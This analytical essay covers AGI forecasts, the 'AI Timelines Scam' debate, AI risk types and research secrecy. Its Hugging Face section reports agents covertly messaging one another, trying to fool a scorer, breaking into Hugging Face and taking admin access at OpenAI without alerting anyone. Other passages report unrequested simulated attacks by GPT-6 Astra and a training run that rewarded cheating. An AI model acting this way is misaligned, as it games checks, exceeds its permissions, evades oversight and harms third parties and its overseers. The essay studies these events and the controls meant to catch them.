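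By contrast, when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the forecasts in early 2026, some leaders of the big AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. These leaders have seen more than most of the panel, but they also run companies whose value depends on how soon AGI arrives.

### What each definition does to the dates

| Survey | What has to be true | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
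| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: "full automation of labor" | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

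The first two rows are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. The wording is a more likely cause. Respondents may have pictured surgeons and head teachers when they read "every occupation", and a list of separate exercises when they read "every task".

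Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, how the question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance of success reaches 50%, and others for the chance of success by a given year. A person with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both. Since the answers don't match, many respondents probably form an opinion when asked.

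The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding in a different way. A system that outdid nearly all professionals in every office job except one would fail it, as would a system that cost six times as much as a person. Chen and colleagues think current LLMs already have general intelligence, but they set a much lower standard, so they could consistently accept the panel's date.

The condition "if it happens before 2100" also makes the date look earlier than it is. Half of 80% is 40%, so the median answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They imply about 20% by 2039, the year by which the median expert puts the conditional chance at 25%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

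The panel is also forecasting its own future agreement. A member might expect AGI in 2040 but think that colleagues will take until 2045 to admit it. An earlier question of this type drew criticism in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events, and had presented the answers as the probability of each. These can differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out. One critic also complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left people who expected less without a suitable option.

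Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

None of the AGI dates has arrived, so nobody can score them. Shorter forecasts by the same groups give some idea of their record.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but LLMs were doing so by 2023. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune an LLM by itself. The last of these has very probably happened already, because in 2026 the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering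 for two machine learning projects, which is at least as hard.

The median date experts gave for machines outperforming people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT had appeared in between, which could justify a large revision. But forecasters who use their information well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, so a group that keeps revising in one direction has probably been too slow to learn. Some individuals do better in this respect. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who publish detailed AGI forecasts, moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

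The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress. When its survey opened in April 2026, the longest task that any model completed with 80% reliability on METR's test took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

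Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than the recent trend. With the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, the forecast would have been about six hours. The experts apparently either discounted the recent acceleration or did not know about it. They may still be right that the acceleration won't last, but the first new measurement was evidence against that.

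Large surveys have recently been too cautious about narrow, measurable milestones, but famous experts have often been too bold about whole professions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. AGI resembles the professions more than the milestones, but neither record shows how to correct a forecast of it.

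### "The AI Timelines Scam"

A poor record might come from honest error. Jessica Taylor argued that something else was also at work. She had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that by then kept most of its new research private, and in July 2019 she published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.)

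Taylor starts from an AI organisation that claims AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of the reasons for thinking so must stay secret because publishing them would help someone build AGI even sooner. Each of these claims may be true, but together they leave outsiders unable to check the forecast.

Project leaders who say AI is possible soon will tend to raise more money, because an AI project is worth more if they are right. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, for example, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a programme worth about a billion euros, but no one had simulated a human brain by 2019.

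Taylor also thought that the field discouraged criticism. When Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter what deep learning could not do, other researchers responded that everybody already knew this, or that he should offer a solution. But people can notice a problem without knowing how to solve it, and if only those with solutions may speak, outsiders will hear about a problem only once someone has solved it. One of the researchers Taylor quoted complained that she had taken his words slightly out of context, and she apologised and added a note to the essay.

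In the discussion that followed, she said she was not arguing that because businesses are foolish about timelines, the opposite must be right. She agreed that researchers also feel pressure to conform to mainstream opinion, which then favoured medium or long timelines. In her view, a scam did not require conscious lying. She did not know how far the American financier Bernie Madoff knew he was deceiving people, but he ran a pyramid scheme either way. She also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found merit in the technical arguments that AGI was near.

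### Biases in both directions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that "scam" and "lie" are the wrong words for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. If he called Taylor a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everyone else, he argued, she would have every right to take offence. He also thought she had chosen her examples selectively. Someone could make Democratic voters look like dupes by listing all the reasons for their support, from family loyalty to campaign advertising, without mentioning that Republicans have such reasons too. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying in public.

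Taylor answered that a court doesn't dismiss a case because a lawyer could have argued the other side, and that she could not honestly have written an equally strong essay about bias towards long timelines. Others in the discussion thought there was plenty of evidence for such an essay. In their view, it was more respectable to predict that AGI was far away because researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, had all said publicly that AGI was far away. AAAI similarly says that researchers learned from those winters to avoid speculating about the future.

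Alexander also objected that most people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors, so the profit motive could not explain their views. Sarah Constantin, another participant, replied that such people have even stronger incentives than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. Universities and think tanks sell advice, and "this has great opportunities and great risks" is a good advertisement for it. She added that the opportunities and risks might still be real.

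Alexander is right about the word, and Taylor's essay would have lost little without it. She showed that there is pressure to predict near dates, but not that it outweighs the pressure to predict distant ones. The balance also differs between groups. A professor who remembers an AI winter faces very different pressures from the head of a company seeking investors, who is far more likely to appear in the news. Tech Brew (2025) reports that another survey of AI researchers found a wide range of views. Its authors said these were being drowned out by "the loud voices of a few powerful people".

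People's plans can also make them sound more certain that AGI is near than they are. Someone may think there is only a one in five chance of AGI within ten years, but spend most of their time preparing for that case because later dates leave more time to prepare. This can be sensible, but a listener who hears only the plan may mistake it for a prediction. Taylor's answer was that people should first estimate how probable each outcome is, and only then decide how much weight to give it in their plans.

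Another participant, who writes as Vaniver, pointed out that secrecy distorts the debate. Suppose Alice knows an easy way to make a biological weapon and keeps it secret. Someone else publishes an essay arguing that such weapons are very hard to make, so defences are a waste of money. Alice cannot reply with the recipe, because that would do more harm than the mistaken essay. If people who have technical reasons to believe general AI is near behave like Alice, the public will see many objections to their view and few good answers. The lack of a public answer is then only weak evidence that none exists, though someone with no answer could also claim to be keeping one secret.

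### What has happened to the technical case

During the discussion, Taylor asked why anyone should expect AGI soon if everyone already knew that deep learning couldn't reason. That was a fair question in 2019, but deep learning can now reason, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Models solve most competition problems even after researchers change the numbers, and GPT-6 Astra has proved open conjectures under conditions that a third party controlled. Someone who had dismissed the technical arguments in 2019 would have been badly unprepared for this.

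One participant returned to the discussion six years later and admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The boosters had been right that most people underrated it. This doesn't refute Taylor's account of their incentives, because people can have an incentive to promote AI and still be right about it.

The forecast at the start of her essay runs from 2019 to 2039, so it is still unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039, on their strict definition, at about one in five. An organisation that called it probable was overconfident by their estimate, but too cautious by the estimates of several laboratory leaders.

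### How far a secret should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an organisation has strong evidence that AGI is near. The organisation then announces that it has such evidence but cannot reveal it. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(claim if the evidence is strong) ÷ P(claim if the evidence is weak).

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose an organisation with strong evidence would make the announcement 90% of the time, and one with weak evidence, which also needs funds and believes in its work, would make it 80% of the time. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 0.28, a probability of 22%, so the announcement should raise the listener's estimate by two percentage points. Silence would have been more informative, since it would have lowered the estimate to 11%.

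Much of the disagreement between Taylor and Alexander is about the 80% figure. If fear of looking foolish keeps most organisations with weak evidence quiet, so that only 30% of them make the claim, the listener should raise their estimate from 20% to 43%. Alexander himself used Bayes' rule against Taylor, arguing that nobody should change their mind because of something they would have heard whether or not it was true, and that argument works equally well against the secret evidence.

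Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten organisations made the claim independently, each with the 90% and 80% figures, the probability would rise from 22% to 45%, but it would stay at 22% if all ten had heard the same rumour from one researcher.

One participant in the discussion gave an example of what can happen when people trust unexplained confidence. The United States said the Space Shuttle would save money, but the figures plainly did not support this. On this account, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it. There was none, but the assumption led the Soviets to build a shuttle of their own.

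Taylor proposed showing the evidence to a third person whom both sides trust. Suppose this arbiter would vouch for strong evidence 80% of the time and for weak evidence 10% of the time. Starting from the 22% that followed the announcement:

| What the arbiter does | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|
| Vouches for the evidence | 69% |
| Declines to vouch for it | 6% |
| Vouches for it, but would vouch for weak evidence 60% of the time | 27% |

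The last row shows why the choice of arbiter matters. A friend of the organisation, or someone who depends on the same funders, adds little. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Vaniver doubted that generally trusted arbiters exist, since people often trust someone for private reasons, such as having talked to her and found her sensible. Taylor agreed that no one person has everyone's trust, but thought two parties could often find someone they both trust.

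An organisation can also disclose part of its reasoning. Another participant suggested publishing the full forecast, with a probability for each period, and stating how much of it depends on private technical reasons and how much on public arguments. Outsiders could then criticise the public arguments, and the organisation could build trust in its private reasons by making shorter-term forecasts, for example of the next year's time horizons or benchmark scores. If those reasons are as good as the organisation thinks, its forecasts should regularly beat those of people who don't know them.

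## Whether danger depends on general intelligence

Surveys ask when AGI will arrive, and many people take that date as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. If they are right, anyone who thinks AGI is far away can infer that present systems are safe. But the harm a system can do depends on its skills, on what people let it do, and on how persistently it pursues a goal. Different risks need different combinations of these:

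| Risk | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Misuse in one field: someone uses a system to do harm on purpose | Strong skill in that field |
| Loss of control: a system pursues a goal in ways its operators don't want and can't easily stop | Persistent pursuit of the goal across different settings |
| Accidents: a system makes a harmful mistake | Unreliability, and people who rely on the system anyway |
| Self-accelerating research: AI speeds up the work that produces better AI | Competence at AI research |

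A narrow system can be very good at one task, and for some tasks that is enough to make it dangerous. Narrowness does protect people when the task is harmless, as with a chess program.

### Misuse in one field

The clearest example of a dangerous narrow system comes from drug discovery. Chemists use models to propose new molecules and to predict which ones would be poisonous, so they can avoid those. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that when they set such a model to look for toxic molecules instead, it proposed thousands within hours. The model couldn't hold a conversation or plan a shopping trip, and no definition of general intelligence would include it.

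Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules on their list, and the model's predictions could be wrong. Turning the list into a weapon would also require materials, equipment and practical skill, so a narrow tool of this kind is most dangerous when used by people who already have them. A novice would also need help with many different steps, which a broader system such as an LLM might provide.

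*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs provide that help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the ordinary internet. The others could also use leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

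Of the 77 people with LLMs, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) without. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

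LLMs had already done better than experts on some written biology tests, so the study's result is a good example of test scores overstating practical value. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs became less convinced that LLMs were helping.

The trial is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the direct comparison is compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial also didn't test experienced scientists, and models have improved a lot since then.

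Hacking has few physical steps, so skill at it can do harm more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in May 2026 that models were improving on its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September it reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust, took place entirely in simulation, and nobody had asked for them.

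These percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often each model attempted an attack and how skilled it was. If Astra made more attempts than Sol but was no more skilled, the result is mainly evidence about loss of control. If it made equally many attempts and succeeded more often, the result is mainly evidence about misuse, because a criminal could ask it for the same attack.

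Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They recommend resilience, or making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They would put most defences against misuse where the attacks arrive. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a filter at the receiving end can examine the sender and the links.

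The view that AI is a normal technology does not require LLMs to be weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who adopted this view after GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but a criminal can use one without approval, and a single capable attacker can target thousands of firms that run out-of-date software. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders get the same tools and can find the weaknesses first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders fix the weaknesses they find, which has little to do with whether the tools are intelligent.

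### LeCun and the house cat

Yann LeCun rejects the idea that present AI poses an existential threat. He said in 2024 that someone should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than people. According to Mint, LeCun and two other prominent researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, think AI is still far from human-like intelligence. LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that designers will choose the goals of future systems.

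This is a good answer to stories in which a machine outwits all of humanity. To do that, a system would have to plan well in many unfamiliar situations while people worked against it. But a system can come into conflict with people without wanting to dominate them. It only has to break rules when doing so helps it complete a task, and this happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program by a particular route and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what went wrong. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another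 AI safety organisation. They describe the following sequence:

1. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete by the required route.
2. They soon found a shortcut to the hidden codes. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them.
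3. They looked for a way to fool this scorer, and the search for clues led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
4. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company and got deep into its systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its scorer never checked the method. The agents could have submitted the codes days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and by 19 July agents also had administrator access to a group of computers inside OpenAI.

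The agents' competence was very uneven. They divided up the work, shared what they learned and reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. But they also spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. When some of their virtual computers restarted unexpectedly, agents confidently announced patterns in the restarts that other agents soon disproved. The agents still got into Hugging Face, despite mistakes that a sceptic could reasonably cite as evidence of poor judgement.

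It took longer to establish what the agents were trying to do. The later investigation found that many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, which contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

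There is little sign that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly sought information about the scorer and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others, and agents often adopted goals from messages that others had left. OpenAI had told each agent to use only the intended route. But it found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded elaborate cheating, which increased during the run. This is a problem for LeCun's assurance that designers will choose a system's goals, because OpenAI did not choose cheating as a goal.

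The agents needed enough breadth to read a research paper, write software, negotiate with one another and find a new approach when one failed, which no chess program could do. But nearly all of this was work on computers, and it did not require the full range of an educated adult's abilities. Loss of control therefore takes some generality, but less than most definitions of AGI require.

The incident was also far from irreversible. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of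 control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The break-in makes this fear easier to understand, but does not show how likely such a catastrophe is.

Part of the story supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They recommend ordinary engineering controls, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what those systems can reach, and OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's product guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But controls work only if people apply them and act on the results. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

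The incident is harder to reconcile with another of their arguments, that a system which pursues its goals in harmful ways will fail in small matters long before anyone trusts it with real power. The agents did misbehave in smaller ways first, but they then took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them.

### Accidents and reliance

Gary Marcus doubts that LLMs are intelligent and considers them dangerous partly for that reason. In a 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he warned about mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has growing access to the world.

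An unreliable system does little harm if nobody relies on it, and making it more reliable can increase the harm if people then stop checking. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 10% of its reports, and wary staff catch 95% of the mistakes. Then 0.5% of all reports contain a mistake that nobody notices. If a better version makes mistakes in 1% of reports, but the staff relax and catch 20% of the mistakes, the share of reports with an unnoticed mistake rises to 0.8%.

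The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. People could not have read them all in the time available, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was more than the investigators could check. The investigators missed some of the errors for a while, and they expect that others remain. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their counts of the attacking agents' motives therefore deserve some caution.

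A critic of Marcus could reply that unreliability also limits harm. Businesses have good reason to avoid a system that often fails, and criminals would prefer one that works. If a lack of intelligence were the main source of danger, more capable models should be safer, but Astra completed more unrequested attacks than Sol. Marcus is right that a system can be dangerous without being intelligent, but greater intelligence would not necessarily make it safe.

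### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and progress keeps getting faster. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that some leading developers think machines have already started to accelerate their own development.

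The best reply is that a feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong it would have to be. Progress would keep accelerating, even with no more researchers or chips, if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

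The first term measures how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last term measures how much a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rises when algorithms improve, and they estimate it at 6.5. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

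To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period to reach the threshold.

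Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is based on engineers' opinions of their own work. METR's programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Engineering is also only part of research, which needs computing power for experiments as well.

But an average can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the latest rate would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, so their result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

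Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. The rise suggests that Claude is getting better at research very quickly, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. If the 26% refers to working time, and that work took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The share also leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead. The 26% can't be put directly into the formula, because it doesn't show how much productivity rises with each point of capability.

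Even a self-sustaining loop would not necessarily produce an explosion. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new system takes at least a month, the loop can run at most 12 times a year. Twelve large improvements in a year could still overwhelm the people trying to keep such systems safe.

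### If the sceptics are right

How much danger remains depends on which sceptics are right. If Bender and Koller are right that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, all four risks remain. A break-in, for example, does the same damage whether or not the system understands what it is doing.

If present systems instead lack breadth, and fail whenever a situation differs too much from their training, people can still misuse them and they can still cause accidents. A system that can only design molecules can design a toxic one, and brittleness itself causes accidents. People could also lose control of these systems in areas where the systems are skilled, such as computer networks. But a lasting takeover would be much less likely, because it would require competence in many unfamiliar situations against determined opposition. LeCun's argument is therefore sound for a takeover, as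 long as the systems stay narrow.

Today's systems may not stay narrow, even if the sceptics are right about them now. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the results. Acceleration could stay confined to those skills for a long time. But a system good only at improving benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which is the ability Chollet considers the core of intelligence, and so help to produce a general system.

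## When secrecy about AI research is worth its cost

Someone convinced that AI is dangerous still has to show that secrecy would reduce the danger. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or only a general idea. Drawing attention to something already public can also be hazardous. Al-Qaeda, for example, started exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. A conspicuous effort to hide something can attract attention too, so secrecy isn't always the safe choice.

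### What openness changes

Six years later Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), examined what happens when AI developers release their code and publish their ideas as promptly as they can. He expects the short-term effects to be mostly good, because software costs almost nothing to copy and openness lets more people use existing techniques. The effect on the speed of later research is less clear. Companies may invest less in new ideas if they can't keep the profits, but open laboratories duplicate less of one another's work and can more easily hire researchers who want to publish. Bostrom's best guess is that a laboratory that chooses to be more open speeds up progress slightly.

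His main worry is about the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If openness gives every developer the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader is less far ahead. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make its system safe once everything else works. With an eight-month lead, it can do this work and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to two months, a less careful rival will finish four months before the leader does. The leader faces the same problem if the safe version of its system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

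Openness also lets more developers get close to the leaders, which makes it more likely that one of them is reckless. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of skipping safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

But openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders look for faults. Bostrom suggests that outside scrutiny may help safety more than capability, because developers soon notice if their system doesn't work but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. He gives less weight to the argument that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers who share code may also share its flaws.

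His advice therefore depends on what a developer might release. He favours openness about safety techniques, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, though it may also intensify the race. He thinks the best policy for code and scientific ideas may change over time. If dangerous AI is decades away, the argument for withholding a method now is weaker, because the method would probably have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could publish now and stop when the danger gets close. But keeping that option gives rivals less reason to believe any promise to share the final result, and a believable promise could make the race less intense.

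The value of delay also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and expects advanced AI to save many of them, has a strong reason to want it soon. But someone who gives future generations equal weight would accept a long delay for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

### Attackers and defenders

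Published research can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine which group gains more and warn AI researchers against simply copying the customs of computer security, where publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Once a company knows about the flaw, it can usually write a patch and easily send it to every user. But if a paper explains how to generate very persuasive lies, there is no similar fix to give the public.

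Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. It also helps them less if they can't use the knowledge. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a result. Sixty would find it themselves, and another 30 couldn't use it even if they read the paper, so publication adds ten attackers, for a total of 70. But it also warns defenders, who would otherwise be unprepared and fail to stop any of the 60. If the paper helps defenders stop half of the attackers, 35 succeed instead of 60, but if no defence exists, 70 succeed. In this example, publication reduces harm if it lets defenders stop more than one attacker in seven.

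The form of the release also matters. Turning an idea into a working system takes skilled staff and often a lot of computing power. Releasing code reduces the skill required, and releasing trained weights removes the need to train a model. If the laboratory in the example released weights, perhaps 95 of the 100 groups could use them. Publication would then add 35 attackers, and defenders would have to stop about 37% of the total to offset the increase. They would also have to act quickly, since a group with the weights could start at once.

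### Whether secrecy weakens those who keep it

Secrecy may harm an organisation even when it keeps attackers out. Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had run a large research laboratory, made this argument about military technology in "The Weapon of Openness". He took the phrase from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought that a democracy gained more from openness than its enemies did. Kantrowitz was writing about how technology develops during a long peacetime rivalry, and he accepted that armies need secrets in wartime and that submarines should hide their positions.

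He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons to protect. In open science, an outsider can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal. In a secret project, the only people who know enough to object work for the people who made the mistake, so whoever has more influence wins. New ideas face a similar obstacle, because inventors often have to convince someone outside an organisation before anyone inside it will listen.

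Kantrowitz also thought the damage grew with time. Once some people find that they can use secrecy to hide waste or get ahead of colleagues, others copy them. This takes a while, so a new organisation can benefit from secrecy at first. He believed secret research worked so well for the United States in the Second World War because its scientists had only recently left open laboratories and still behaved as they had there.

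Kantrowitz's best example is cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on it because he feared it would show other countries that their codes were insecure, or produce codes that the NSA couldn't break. Kantrowitz reasoned that if a handful of mathematicians working in the open could find things that foreign governments' secret programmes would miss, American secret programmes might be missing things too. He therefore recommended running small open programmes alongside classified ones, without access to their secrets. For instance, a country could hide the design of a particular missile decoy while publishing research on how decoys work in general.

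Critics reply that Kantrowitz gives few examples and no measurements. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret and don't seem to suffer the decline he describes, possibly because their secrets rarely last more than a few years and customers reject bad products. The NSA itself, after about two decades of working in secret, probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important way of attacking ciphers, years before open researchers did. Military contractors and research agencies that had kept secrets since the 1950s did not look obviously worse in the 1980s.

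The two sides agree that secrecy does harm but disagree about whether the harm keeps growing. The critics are right that Kantrowitz hasn't shown that it does. But the apparent health of secret organisations is weak evidence against him, because they can hide their failures and rising budgets could have offset a decline. His claim about cherished errors is more convincing than his claim about inevitable decay, because it only requires that people sometimes protect their own mistakes.

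### Who gets delayed

In 2019, MIRI's policy of keeping most new research private led to an argument about what secrecy can achieve. One critic, who had spent much of a career around organisations with secrets, argued that any information interesting enough to hide will eventually get out. On this view, secrecy only slows its spread, and the spread is uneven. An idea may go unnoticed for years, then reach someone who sees why it matters and tells a whole community within days.

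The critic also thought MIRI's secrecy would slow its allies more than its rivals. Other safety researchers would hear of an idea late and through rumours, and would have to work out in every conversation what they were allowed to say. MIRI couldn't solve this by telling everyone who needed to know, because it didn't know who they all were. But if the idea reached one person at a large company or government agency, the whole organisation might soon have it. These organisations are also better at keeping secrets, so MIRI would be less likely to hear about any improvements they made.

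Secrecy can do harm when it delays safety work more than it delays rivals. If keeping an idea secret delays a rival's dangerous system by three months but delays the safety work that depends on the same idea by nine, that work will be six months further behind when the system arrives than it would have been without secrecy.

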